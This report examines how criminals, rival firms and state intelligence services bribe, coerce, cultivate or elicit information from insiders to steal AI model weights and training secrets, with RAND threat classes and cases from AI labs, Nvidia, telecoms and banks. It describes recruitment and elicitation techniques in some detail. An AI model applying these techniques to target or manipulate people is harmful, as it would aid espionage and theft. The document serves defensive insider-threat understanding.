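# Bribery and coercion of AI lab employees to steal model weights and secrets

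## What insider recruitment is and what recruiters want from an AI lab

Insider recruitment means getting someone with authorised access to an organisation to act for an outsider, through payment, persuasion or threats. Intelligence services have long done this, and criminal groups and companies use the same method to get money, customer records and trade secrets. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, are a newer target. In July 2026 former US officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

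### Who counts as an insider

Official definitions of an insider are now based on access. *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or once had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. Its examples include contractors, vendors, custodians and repair staff. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) adopted almost the same wording in May 2023. Until then, its definition had covered only people who exploited their legitimate access or intended to. The change matters because recruiters start with people who have done nothing wrong yet, whom the older definition excluded.

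Even the access test is unclear in some cases. In 2024 someone put a model from the French company Mistral online without permission, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an "overenthusiastic employee" of a customer. Sella Nevo, a security researcher at the US research organisation RAND, described the leak in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). By that account, the leaker had legitimate access to the model but did not work for Mistral.

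A recruited insider acts for an outside party because of payment, persuasion or threats. A job offer is also a payment, which complicates this definition. INSA's *Insider Threats and Commercial Espionage* (2021), from a US association of intelligence agencies and contractors, describes how Ticketmaster hired a former employee of the rival ticket seller Crowdsurge and used that person's credentials to look at Crowdsurge's data. Prosecutors said executives began asking for information within weeks.

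A self-starting insider decides to steal without being approached, though a buyer may appear later. INSA describes an engineer in Google's self-driving car division who downloaded thousands of project files, quit, founded a company and sold it to Uber within months. Whether such an insider counts as self-starting or recruited depends on when the buyer became interested, which investigators may struggle to establish.

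A placed insider takes a job in order to act for an outside party. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told US securities regulators in 2026 that people using false identities had sought work there and that it expected more of them. Anthropic also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. An applicant who uses a false name only to get the salary, and later gives in to such pressure, is a recruited insider, even though the false name makes them look like a placed one. Older British guidance, CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk*, already recognised that some insiders join in order to act and others turn during their employment.

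The best available count of how often outsiders recruit insiders is the Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019), which draws on about 1,100 malicious insiders in US cases. Outsiders recruited or induced 157 of them (14.0%), and competitors recruited or induced 29 (2.4%). A larger group of 238 (21.3%) colluded with someone outside, so at least several dozen worked with an outsider who, on the record, had not recruited them. These shares probably understate the problem for an AI lab, because the data come mostly from federal criminal courts and cover fraud, sabotage, theft of intellectual property and misuse, with no category for espionage. The data also omit insiders who took money from a foreign intelligence service and were never caught.

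### The two targets: weights and insights

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) singled them out for protection because they are the end product of a costly process. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both old models now. Running a finished model, by contrast, cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief with the weights still needs the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may partly reveal, and hardware to run the model. After that, there is little to stop abuse. Nevo pointed out to Rodriguez and Harris that a company's monitoring no longer applies once someone else runs the model, and that a thief can train away its guardrails.

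The size of model weights helps defenders, because copying terabytes of files takes time and leaves traces. A lab can also keep the weights on a few guarded servers. Most staff who use a model never need to read the whole file, so the lab can give them a narrow software interface instead.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern training, such as a better architecture or a new way of cleaning data. Others apply after the main training run, or make a finished model cheaper to operate. Together, they halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, per year, which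 the RAND team rounds to three.

A lab's insights are spread across code on developers' laptops, design documents, chat logs, and the memories of researchers and executives, so no lab can lock them in one room. How hard an insight is to protect depends on its size, how many people need it for their work, where it is stored, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. An entire training pipeline may take tens of thousands of lines of code, but the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is compact enough that an idea like it could leak through an overheard phone call, according to participants in RAND's expert workshop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so a listening device may be enough to steal a valuable one. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta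 and Croxton, 2026) reports that an alleged attempt to record at OpenAI in October 2026 prompted researchers to call for tighter limits on employees' access.

Stolen weights give the thief one working model immediately, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had obtained the method before publication would not have gained a model, but could have made each later model much more usable.

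### Who recruits, and what they can offer or threaten

Criminal groups mostly want money. CISA uses the term "collusive threats" for insiders working with an outside party, and notes that these cases often involve cybercriminals who recruit staff for fraud, theft of intellectual property or espionage. Weights are more useful to such a group than training methods, since running a model takes far less computing power than training one. A training method would be nearly useless to a gang with no computing cluster, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that it could sell the insight to someone better equipped. Criminals can offer insiders cash or threaten them with exposure or violence.

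A rival AI company already has models, chips and engineers, so it can quickly use an insight from another lab. Stolen weights would be awkward to use openly, because a product built on them could reveal the theft. A rival would naturally recruit by offering a better job, which is hard to police because people in this industry often change employers and take what they know with them. Companies are less likely to make threats, though they can put legal or financial pressure on a person or a smaller firm.

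State intelligence services may want both model weights and secrets, and they have the most ways to recruit insiders. INSA describes China's Thousand Talents Program and more than 200 similar schemes. It says that under them, researchers in the United States pass proprietary data to Chinese institutions for payments they usually do not disclose. States can also appeal to loyalty or ideology. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention threats of physical, legal and financial harm, which in extreme cases extend to family members. A government can make such threats under legal cover on its own territory, which gangs and companies cannot do.

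American writing on this subject focuses mostly on China, but the evidence for that focus is uneven. INSA reports that more than half of prosecutions under the US Economic Espionage Act have some connection to China, and that 20% of American companies say Chinese entities have stolen their intellectual property. The share of prosecutions partly reflects where prosecutors look, and the Justice Department launched a dedicated China Initiative in 2018. The 20% figure is based on what companies believe happened to them. Both figures are consistent with China being the most active recruiter, but they are weak evidence of how often it recruits staff at AI labs.

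### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), by what they can spend on a single operation. Each class has a security level with the same number, which describes what it would take to stop those attackers.

| Class | Typical actor | People and time | Budget | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
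| OC2 | Professional hacker, opportunistic | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicate, industrial spies; also insiders | Ten professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored group, standard operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top state, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

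RAND makes weaker claims for the higher levels. It says an SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, but for SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly claim the system thwarts most top-priority operations. The levels are cumulative, and the 2026 report adds a parallel set for insights, ISL1 to ISL5. A lab may reasonably aim for different levels for weights and insights, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights.

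Insiders fit awkwardly in this scheme because an employee who decides to steal has a tiny budget but starts with a lot of access. RAND put them in OC3 because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a crime syndicate. SL2's threat model excludes insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A lab at SL2 may therefore have very competent defences against hackers and still be vulnerable to theft by its own staff.

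The OC3 label best fits insiders who act on their own initiative. An engineer working for a foreign intelligence service combines an employee's access with a state's money and patience, and RAND's description of OC4 includes people experienced in human intelligence gathering. A lab worried about state recruitment should therefore probably aim for SL4 or SL5, since SL3 seems to protect mainly against employees who act alone or for a criminal buyer.

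### Seven human routes to a secret

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain insights, in nine categories. One category is human intelligence, meaning attacks that work on people instead of machines, and it has seven routes:

- Bribes and cooperation: paying or persuading someone to help, including people who already hold a grudge or serve a cause.
- Extortion: threatening harm. A recruiter may create the leverage by coaxing a person into a small breach and then threatening to report it.
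- Seduction: using a romantic or sexual relationship to gain information or lasting access. In November 2026 a Chinese spokesperson rejected claims that Beijing had used a woman to spy on the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to PBS News' *China dismisses claims of spy plot involving Nvidia CEO Huang* (2026).
- Candidate placement: training one's own people until they are strong applicants for sensitive jobs.
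- Organisational leverage: gaining a hold over the whole company, for instance through an investment that looks innocent at first.
- Former employees: drawing on what people still know or hold after they leave, sometimes without their realising that it is secret.
- Elicitation: steering a friendly conversation so that someone gives away more than they meant to.

The 2024 report on weights listed only five human routes to theft. It left out seduction, former employees and elicitation, and the RAND team describes the last two as specific to insights. A researcher can easily explain a training trick in conversation but can't recite terabytes of weights.

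The 20 experts RAND consulted for its 2026 report consistently treated human intelligence as the highest-priority category of threat. They came from security engineering and from AI research, safety, hardware and software security, and they also scored how feasible each attack route is for each class of attacker. The ranking reflects the informed judgement of a small group rather than a count of incidents. It also covers more than bribery and coercion, since much of the worry was about employees accidentally revealing information at conferences or in casual conversation. Opinions on human intelligence attacks varied a great deal among the 32 experts interviewed in 2024, though most agreed that insiders were a serious risk.

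### Why recruitment gets past defences built against hackers

In the sequence Nevo described to Rodriguez and Harris, an outside hacker steals weights by getting malicious code onto an employee's computer, moving from there to the company's servers, finding the weights, copying them and sending them out. Most security spending goes on making those steps hard or noticeable. Firewalls, software updates and strong logins are all meant to ensure that the person at the keyboard is who they claim to be.

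A recruited employee has a real password, their own security key, and permission to open the file. As INSA puts it, an insider's legitimate access can disguise illegitimate intentions. Insiders also know which rules the company enforces loosely, and they can supply the context needed to understand a stolen document. Of the hacker's steps, they need only the last two, copying the file and sending it out, so those are where technical controls can still do some good. An employee who has memorised an insight doesn't need even those steps.

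Each additional person with access to the weights raises the risk of a leak. Nevo argues that no head of a frontier lab has 50 employees whom they could each trust with at least 98% confidence not to steal the weights, given how valuable the weights are and the bribes or threats employees might face. Even if a lab had 50 employees who were each 98% trustworthy, and all of them could read the full weights, the chance that none would leak them is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. That leaves about a 64% chance of a leak. With five such people, the chance drops to about 10%.

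The 98% figure is illustrative. It assumes that people decide independently, which would not hold if a recruiter worked through a circle of friends, and it leaves out whether anyone approaches these people at all. Still, the direction of the effect is hard to dispute, and the problem is worse for insights, because engineers and IT staff often have to know a technique before the lab can use it.

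## How recruiters find and approach employees

Randy Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes the routine intelligence services use to recruit agents. Officers spot a person with useful access, assess what might motivate them, develop a relationship, and only then make the offer. Criminals often skip assessing the person and developing a relationship. Both methods fit into four stages: spotting, first contact, building a relationship, and the request.

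### What the recruiter needs at each stage

A recruiter looking for a target needs a name, some idea of what that person has access to, and preferably a reason they might say yes, such as debt. Taiwan says that Chinese operatives search social media for soldiers who owe money, offer them loans, and then press them for secrets and introductions to colleagues (Martin and Heijmans, 2026, *Nvidia Scandal Raises New Concerns About Scale of Chinese Spying*). Targets can't break off while a recruiter is still picking them out, because they don't know it is happening. They can publish less about themselves, but this is of limited help to AI researchers, whose names appear on papers and whose job titles appear on LinkedIn.

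Recruiters need the target to reply to their first message, so they give an ordinary reason for writing, such as a job, a speaking invitation, or a question about a paper. This is the easiest point for the target to stop, because they have done nothing wrong and owe nobody anything. They can ignore the message or pass it to their employer's security team.

During the relationship, the recruiter needs the contact to feel normal and the target to feel some obligation. Burkett drew on persuasion research, which finds that people tend to return favours and stay consistent with what they have already agreed to. That is why a small paid lecture can be useful to an intelligence officer even if it contains nothing secret. The target can still get out by telling their employer about the money or the new friend, but this is harder by now because they may like the recruiter and may have kept quiet about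 the first payment.

The recruiter asks the employee to do something, such as send a document or approve a login. Recruiters who work slowly often start with a minor request, partly to see whether the person will do it. An employee can still stop the attempt by refusing, but refusing is riskier after handing over even something small, because the recruiter can use that as a threat. This is the extortion route in RAND's list.

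### Open solicitation

Lapsus$, a loosely organised extortion group with teenage members in Britain and Brazil, advertised publicly for insiders in 2021 and 2022 and did very little to identify potential recruits itself. On its Telegram channel, it asked for employees of telecoms companies, large software and games companies, call-centre firms and server hosts, and named some employers, including Microsoft and Apple. The group wrote that it wanted network access, not data.

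Microsoft, itself one of the group's victims, reproduced the notice in *DEV-0537 criminal actor targeting organizations for data exfiltration and destruction* (2022). According to Microsoft, the group paid insiders to hand over their login details and approve the security prompt, or to let it control a work computer remotely. Microsoft found cases where this worked, some of them involving employees of the target company's suppliers or business partners. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, reported in *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) that the group sometimes paid as much as $20,000 a week for access to a telecoms provider's systems, which it used to take over customers' phone numbers. That weekly payment is twice RAND's budget for an entire OC2 operation, so this group of teenagers was spending at the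 OC3 level.

An advert reaches thousands of people at almost no cost, and the recruiter needs to know nothing about any of them. But it only works on people who are already nearly willing, so an employee who answers is close to being a self-starting insider. The recruiter also can't tell whether the person writing in is an employee, a journalist or a police officer. Targets can easily break off contact by not replying.

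Some recruiters send direct messages to individual employees. *'You'll never need to work again'* (2025), by the BBC's cyber correspondent Joe Tidy, describes one such approach. In July 2025 someone who claimed to speak for Medusa, a ransomware gang, wrote to Tidy on the messaging app Signal and offered him 15% of any ransom in return for access to his work computer. Tidy consulted a senior editor and kept the conversation going, and the offer rose to 25%. The contact also claimed that the gang had made similar deals with staff at other organisations, including a British healthcare company. That claim deserves little weight on its own, because it came from a criminal who was trying to recruit him.

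The recruiter seems to have chosen the wrong person. Tidy suspected that the gang had mistaken a cyber reporter for someone with technical access to the BBC's systems. After several days Tidy stalled, and the gang lost patience and flooded Tidy's phone with requests to approve a login. Approving a single request could have let the gang in. Tidy alerted the BBC's security team, which cut off the account as a precaution. So refusing or not replying may not end an approach from criminals. The recruiter now knows which employee to attack and may try trickery if bribery fails. Tidy had already told an editor about the approach, so the BBC didn't have to work out why the account was under attack.

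### Slow cultivation

Xu Yanjun was an officer in the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), the country's main civilian intelligence agency. From December 2013, according to the US Justice Department, he used false names to look for experts at leading aviation companies and had them invited to China, often to give a talk at a university. Xu and others covered their travel and paid them a stipend.

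One target was an engineer at GE Aviation in Ohio, which made jet-engine fan parts from composite materials that no competitor had managed to copy. In March 2017 the engineer was invited to speak at a Chinese university. The engineer gave the talk there two months later and met Xu, who used an alias. Xu made his first clear request for company information in January 2018, about ten months after the invitation, asking for details of specifications and the design process. By then the engineer was cooperating with the FBI, and GE let the engineer send a two-page document that carried a warning about proprietary information. In February Xu asked for a directory of the files on the engineer's work computer and suggested meeting in Europe.

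Belgian police arrested Xu on 1 April 2018. A jury in Cincinnati convicted him in November 2021, and a judge imposed a 20-year sentence a year later. The United States sent him home in a prisoner exchange in November 2024.

Xu was patient, and before January 2018 he asked for nothing that would have sounded like espionage to a busy engineer. The best place to stop the operation was the invitation to speak. A rule that staff must clear paid talks with their employer first would have put the question to someone with no reason to be flattered. Prosecutors could reconstruct these steps so fully because the FBI was reading the correspondence from late 2017. The evidence is limited because operations that nobody noticed leave no such record.

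Fake recruiters on professional networks make the same kind of first approach to many more people. In April 2021 CPNI, the British protective-security body that preceded NPSA and answered to the domestic security service MI5, launched a campaign called Think Before You Link. CPNI said that fake profiles linked to hostile states had approached at least 10,000 people in Britain over five years. In October 2023 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, told the BBC that Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. These numbers don't show a doubling in two years, because the earlier one covers several states and a fixed period. Both count approaches, not people who went on to give anything away. In November 2025 MI5 warned members of Parliament and their staff about two LinkedIn profiles of supposed headhunters who, it said, were contacting people for the MSS. For this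 first stage of contact, Think Before You Link advises people to recognise the fake profile, report it to a security manager and remove the contact.

Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in Washington in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of a foreign power, worked for Chinese intelligence by setting up a fake consultancy and advertising jobs. Yeo received more than 400 CVs, about 90% of them from US military and government staff with security clearances. Yeo paid some of the applicants to write reports, and took an interest in those who were short of money or unhappy at work. Fake job adverts make it easier for recruiters to find targets, because people with the right access send in their own career histories. AI researchers get so many real offers from headhunters that a fake one would hardly stand out.

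Academics are easier targets than company engineers because giving paid talks abroad is a normal part of their work. German prosecutors allege that a married couple accused in 2026 posed as interpreters and car industry employees to cultivate professors of AI, computer science and aerospace. Martin and Heijmans report that the couple drew some of them to China to give paid lectures that were billed as civilian but whose audiences were state arms companies. If the allegation is right, the couple would have learned who was willing to travel, who took the money without asking questions, and who knew whom, even if the professors revealed nothing they hadn't already published. Universities also teach and study several of the skills an AI lab guards, and a professor with former students at a lab is a natural first contact for a recruiter trying to reach it.

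### Elicitation

In all of these cases, the recruiter eventually wants the target to agree, but elicitation doesn't require agreement because the target thinks it is just a friendly chat. The FBI's brochure *Elicitation Techniques* lists techniques such as flattery, pretending to know more than one does, and making a deliberately false statement in the hope of a correction. For example, someone at a conference dinner might confidently give a wrong explanation of how a lab trains its models, and a researcher from that lab might correct them without feeling that they had leaked anything.

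Drawing out secrets in conversation doesn't fit the stage model well, because the recruiter never makes a request that the target could refuse. Checks on finances and loyalty don't help much, because an honest and contented employee may talk more freely than a resentful one. Good pay doesn't help much either, since employees don't need a financial motive to talk. It seems to matter more whether researchers know, while talking, which facts their employer considers secret. That is often unclear in AI research, where a lab may publish one training trick and hold back the next. Even saying "we tried that and it didn't work" can save a rival an expensive experiment.

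The FBI advises people to steer the conversation away from sensitive topics by answering with a question, saying they don't know, or pointing to something public, and to report the conversation afterwards. People find this hard in a field where they earn respect by explaining things well.

Elicitation can gradually become recruitment. A fake consultancy may begin by paying an employee to answer questions whose answers are public, then ask for a little more detail each time. An employee who is deceived when writing the first report may have worked out what is going on by the fifth.

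### The Nvidia affair

In the most prominent recent allegation, the alleged target was Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI labs use to train their models. *Nvidia Chief Is Seen as Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a New York Times report of 29 October 2026 that American officials had concluded that Alice Huang, an executive at the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset who passed information to Beijing. US surveillance had also revealed a close relationship between her and Jensen Huang, to whom she is not related.

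A US intelligence memo described by the New York Times in November contains the allegation that the MSS recruited Alice Huang to get close to Jensen Huang and gather information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jensen Huang reportedly targeted by Beijing-recruited spy*. Intelligence officials made a weaker claim to congressional staff that month. They said that she had been in contact with an MSS officer since at least spring 2025, but that they had no evidence that the ministry ordered the affair, according to Newsweek reporting cited in Inquisitr's *Alice Huang* (2026). The contacts went on until autumn 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US tracked Alice Huang’s contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026).

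Jensen Huang testified that the two met in 2023 and that the sexual relationship began in the second half of 2024, months before the first MSS contact that officials have described. Perhaps the ministry sent Alice Huang and the earlier contacts are still secret or undiscovered, or perhaps it noticed an existing relationship and recruited the person already in it. In the second case, an employee's confidence that they would spot a spy would be a poor defence, because they would have met a real business contact in the ordinary way. Nvidia's sales team appears to have introduced Alice Huang in 2022 to the Chinese company Alibaba, which became Megaspeed's main customer.

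Senior US officials disagree in public about how firm the case against Alice Huang is. Political Wire's *CIA Director Confirms Alice Huang's Chinese Spy Ties* (2026) quotes the New York Times as saying that John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, "broadly confirmed" ties to Chinese intelligence on 5 December. According to Inquisitr, Ratcliffe spoke of national security concerns and a referral to domestic law enforcement, but did not call her a spy. The next day Attorney General Todd Blanche said, "I don't even know that she is a spy." CBS News' *DOJ investigating Alice Huang for potential foreign agent violations, sources say* reports that the Justice Department is investigating possible foreign-agent offences, separately from an older inquiry into chip exports. Yeo pleaded guilty under one of the laws in question. Prosecutors have not charged Alice Huang with anything, China's foreign ministry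 calls the allegations baseless, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Singapore barred her from returning, for misrepresenting a role at Megaspeed, but its home affairs ministry said that it had not investigated espionage.

Jensen Huang has admitted under oath to the affair and to leaving phones and laptops with Alice Huang on trips, according to lawmakers' accounts in ABC News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening probe as livid lawmakers demand answers* (2026). Asked at a Senate hearing on 3 December whether the board had been misled, Huang replied, "I did not volunteer my affairs to the board of directors" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). On the advice of lawyers, Huang also did not report the relationship to the government while holding a security clearance, according to JC Post's *NVIDIA CEO faces Senate hearing over spy scandal* (2026). Huang denies giving Alice Huang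 sensitive company data and says there was never any reason to suspect a spy. Nvidia's general counsel contradicted Huang's testimony in a separate interview with House committees, according to PBS News' *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Jensen Huang testimony in widening inquiry* (2026). Huang resigned on 12 November and soon returned as chief executive after President Trump intervened.

Nobody has publicly shown that Nvidia lost any secrets, but statements from its board and from Blanche don't rule it out. On 8 November, the board said it had "no reason to believe" that the company's secrets or national security had suffered, but it said this in the same statement that opened its investigation. Two days later, the independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney, to run it. Blanche has said that prosecutors have no evidence on which to charge Jensen Huang or anyone else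 at Nvidia, though Ma (2026) reports in *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'* that Blanche left charges open if evidence turns up. Even if nobody committed a crime, someone could have lost secrets through carelessness.

Examining the old phone and laptop could settle more than the testimony. Jensen Huang told senators that both devices had gone back to the company, and he agreed to cooperate when one senator asked for a forensic examination. Until investigators publish a result, the evidence supports a long relationship, real opportunity, and some contact between Alice Huang and the MSS, but it reveals little about what the ministry asked for or received. In *What Kind of ‘Asset’ Was Alice Huang—and What Did China Want?*, Tatlow wrote in November that the MSS seemed to have pulled off "a massive intelligence coup", which goes well beyond anything officials have made public.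 The ministry may not have been after secrets at all. US officials also suspect that Megaspeed steered restricted chips to China, and someone close to Nvidia's chief executive could help with supply, or influence his views on export rules, without copying any files.

### Choosing targets with AI

Software helped recruiters find people before the current generation of AI models. Yeo told US investigators that LinkedIn's recommendation algorithm was relentless. Yeo checked its new suggestions nearly every day and compared the habit to an addiction. The algorithm was only meant to connect people with similar careers, but a list of such people is close to what an intelligence officer looking for targets wants.

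Language models also help recruiters read and sort information about potential targets. In February 2026 Google's threat intelligence group reported that UNC2970, a North Korean group known for posing as corporate recruiters, had used Google's Gemini model to gather public information and profile valuable targets, including by mapping technical job roles and salaries at cybersecurity and defence companies. UNC2970 usually aims to get malicious software onto the target's computer, so the report is evidence that AI is used to choose whom to deceive, but only indirect evidence that it is used to choose whom to bribe. The research is much the same, however, and a list of who holds which role at what salary would be at least as useful to a briber.

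Automated profiling probably does more to expose the less visible people at AI labs and their suppliers than the best-known researchers, who were always easy to find. An infrastructure engineer or a contractor at a cloud supplier may have better access to the weights than a famous scientist, but a human recruiter would have needed weeks to identify them.

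## Bribery cases at telecoms, banks and technology companies

Criminals who bribe company insiders have mostly paid less visible workers. In the best-documented cases, they approached call-centre agents, bank branch staff and an outsourced IT operator, each of whom could do a routine task that outsiders could not. The payments range from gift cards to an offer of $1 million, and their size has little to do with how much the company lost.

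### Telecoms

The AT&T case ran longest. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme*, Muhammad Fahd, a citizen of Pakistan and Grenada, contacted an employee of an AT&T call centre near Seattle through Facebook in the summer of 2012, using the name Frank Zhang. AT&T was selling phones at a discount or on instalments and locking them to its network. Call-centre staff could unlock phones, and Fahd offered the employee a lot of money to secretly unlock ones that didn't qualify. He also asked for introductions to colleagues. According to the indictment, summarised in the department's *Leader of Conspiracy to Illegally Unlock Cell Phones for Profit Extradited*, he paid some early recruits to identify others who might take a bribe.

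The Record reports that AT&T introduced a new unlocking system in spring 2013 and that the employees Fahd had bribed left or lost their jobs. Fahd then hired a software developer and paid insiders to install malware on AT&T's computers. The malware collected other employees' login details, and later versions let Fahd unlock phones from Pakistan. The new system made bribed employees less useful for unlocking phones themselves, but Fahd could still use those with physical access to the company's computers. AT&T said in a 2015 lawsuit that a jump in unlock requests had led it to discover the malware.

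AT&T counted 1,900,033 unlocked phones and a loss of $201.5 million from customers who stopped paying. According to the indictment, one insider was paid $428,500 over five years, about 0.2% of that loss. Three insiders had pleaded guilty by 2019. Fahd was arrested in Hong Kong in 2018, pleaded guilty in 2020 and was sentenced to 12 years in prison in 2021. The judge remarked that he had continued after learning of the investigation. The Justice Department gives the scheme's length as five years in one statement and seven in the other, and the indictment covers 2012 to 2017.

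In April 2024, T-Mobile staff across the United States began receiving texts from strangers offering $300 for each SIM swap. A SIM swap moves a customer's phone number to a SIM card held by a criminal, who then receives the login codes that banks and email providers send by text. According to The Mobile Report, which broke the story, the senders asked workers to contact them on Telegram and claimed to have found their numbers in T-Mobile's staff directory. Some recipients had already left the company, so the list was probably out of date. T-Mobile denied any breach of its systems, according to Security Boulevard's *SIM Swappers Try Bribing T-Mobile and Verizon Staff $300* (2024).

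*Scammers Are Tempting Telecom Employees with $300 Bribe Offers* (Truță, 2024) reports that Verizon employees posted similar messages on Reddit. A worker at the cable company Charter told Gatlan, a reporter at BleepingComputer, about a $100 offer to reset an email account. The offer seemed to have gone to everyone at the firm.

Some phone company staff accept bribes, though nobody has published a count. A month before the texts became news, a former phone-store manager in New Jersey pleaded guilty to swapping five customers' numbers in 2021 for $1,000 in bitcoin each, plus a share of the profits. According to PhoneArena's *T-Mobile makes it harder for criminals to steal your number*, T-Mobile was preparing a safeguard against unauthorised swaps, and its customers had until then depended on the honesty of whichever shop worker or call-centre agent the criminals reached. The offers continued,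 and PhoneArena's *T-Mobile rep receives shocking request in a text message* describes a worker who turned down repeated requests for customers' home addresses.

### Banks and payment companies

Money launderers bribed branch staff at TD Bank, the US arm of a Canadian lender, to keep accepting very large cash deposits. When the bank pleaded guilty in October 2024, the Justice Department said that one network had moved more than $470 million through it between 2018 and 2021. The network gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000, or about 12 cents for every $1,000 laundered. Its organiser, Da Ying Sze, had pleaded guilty in 2022 to charges that included bribing bank employees. In a separate scheme, five TD employees helped launderers move about $39 million to Colombia by issuing dozens of cash-machine cards.

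Other TD staff could see that something was wrong and, according to court documents, joked about it in emails. The bank agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties, but these were for years of weak monitoring across the whole business, so they are a poor measure of what the gift-card bribes cost it.

A bribe of about $2,700 to an IT operator at C&M Software, a Brazilian company that connected smaller banks to the central bank's instant payment system, Pix, led to a theft of about $150 million. According to the police account in Correio Braziliense's *O maior ataque hacker da história do país* (2025), strangers approached the operator in March 2025 at a bar near his home, already knowing where he worked. He worked for C&M through an outside contractor and described himself online as an electrician with more than 20 years' experience. They paid him R$5,000 at first and R$10,000 later for his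 login and password, a total of about ten times Brazil's monthly minimum wage.

The criminals paid the IT worker to hand over a password, create accounts and enable remote access, and talked him through the steps, according to Greig, in *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft*. LACNIC (2025), the internet address registry for Latin America, dates the remote access commands to May. The group then found the digital keys and certificates that authorised payments on behalf of C&M's client banks. In the early hours of Monday 30 June it sent hundreds of Pix transfers from the accounts those banks held at the central bank. LACNIC blames credentials with too many privileges and a lack of continuous monitoring.

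A security executive told Correio Braziliense that the theft was discovered because a cryptocurrency broker thought one transaction was too big and warned a client of C&M. Police arrested the operator on 3 July, and he confessed. He had never learned the hackers' names. They had told him they would talk about more money after things calmed down.

The estimates of the loss differ because they count different things. Police first reported a loss of more than R$540 million from a single institution, the bank BMP, while LACNIC says two unnamed banks reported losses of R$104 million and R$49 million. By October 2025 the Federal Police put the total at R$813 million, roughly 54,000 times the bribe, according to *Operação dá novo golpe nas finanças do PCC* (Grecchi, 2025). The authorities had frozen R$270 million in the first days. Police raided sites in seven states that October, and The Brazilian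 Report counts 19 arrests, with suspects also held in Spain and Argentina.

C&M says that criminals misused valid credentials, that its software had no flaw, and that some clients had not switched on all the controls it offered. BTW Media points out that no public investigation has traced every step from the operator's login to the final transfers, so it is still uncertain exactly how much the bribe contributed to the theft. The central bank has since barred companies like C&M from holding the private keys that sign their clients' payments. In July 2026 it listed C&M as in "orderly wind-down", without giving a reason.

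Criminals used cash offers to persuade overseas support agents at Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, to copy customer records from the support system, according to the company's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025). The agents could see names, addresses, balances and images of identity documents, but couldn't see passwords or move money. Someone who knows a customer's balance and recent transactions can pass for Coinbase on the phone, and the criminals used the records to talk customers into sending them cryptocurrency.

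Many of these agents worked in Indore, India, for TaskUs, an American outsourcing firm. They earned $500 to $700 a month, according to a source quoted in *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025). A civil complaint on behalf of customers alleges that the criminals paid $200 for each photo of a customer's account and that one agent sometimes took 200 photos a day. At that rate, one photo would have earned an agent about a third of a month's wages, and 200 photos about five years' wages. The second figure is hard to believe, so the alleged rate or number of photos may be too high.

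The extent of the bribery is also disputed. *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) reports that the complaint describes agents recruiting one another from September 2024, with team leaders involved. TaskUs says it found only two employees who stole data, calls the allegations meritless, and claims that criminals also targeted Coinbase's own staff. The company laid off 226 people in Indore in January 2025.

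Coinbase seems to have treated agents caught mishandling data as individual cases until the criminals behind them got in touch. TaskUs caught an agent photographing a work screen with a personal phone, and former employees told Reuters that Coinbase heard about it at once, in January (Claims Journal, 2025). Coinbase said in a filing, quoted in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025), that in earlier months it had noticed some agents looking at data without a business need and had fired them. Its breach notice, published among the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notifications*, gives 11 May 2025 as the date of discovery, the day the criminals emailed to demand $20 million.

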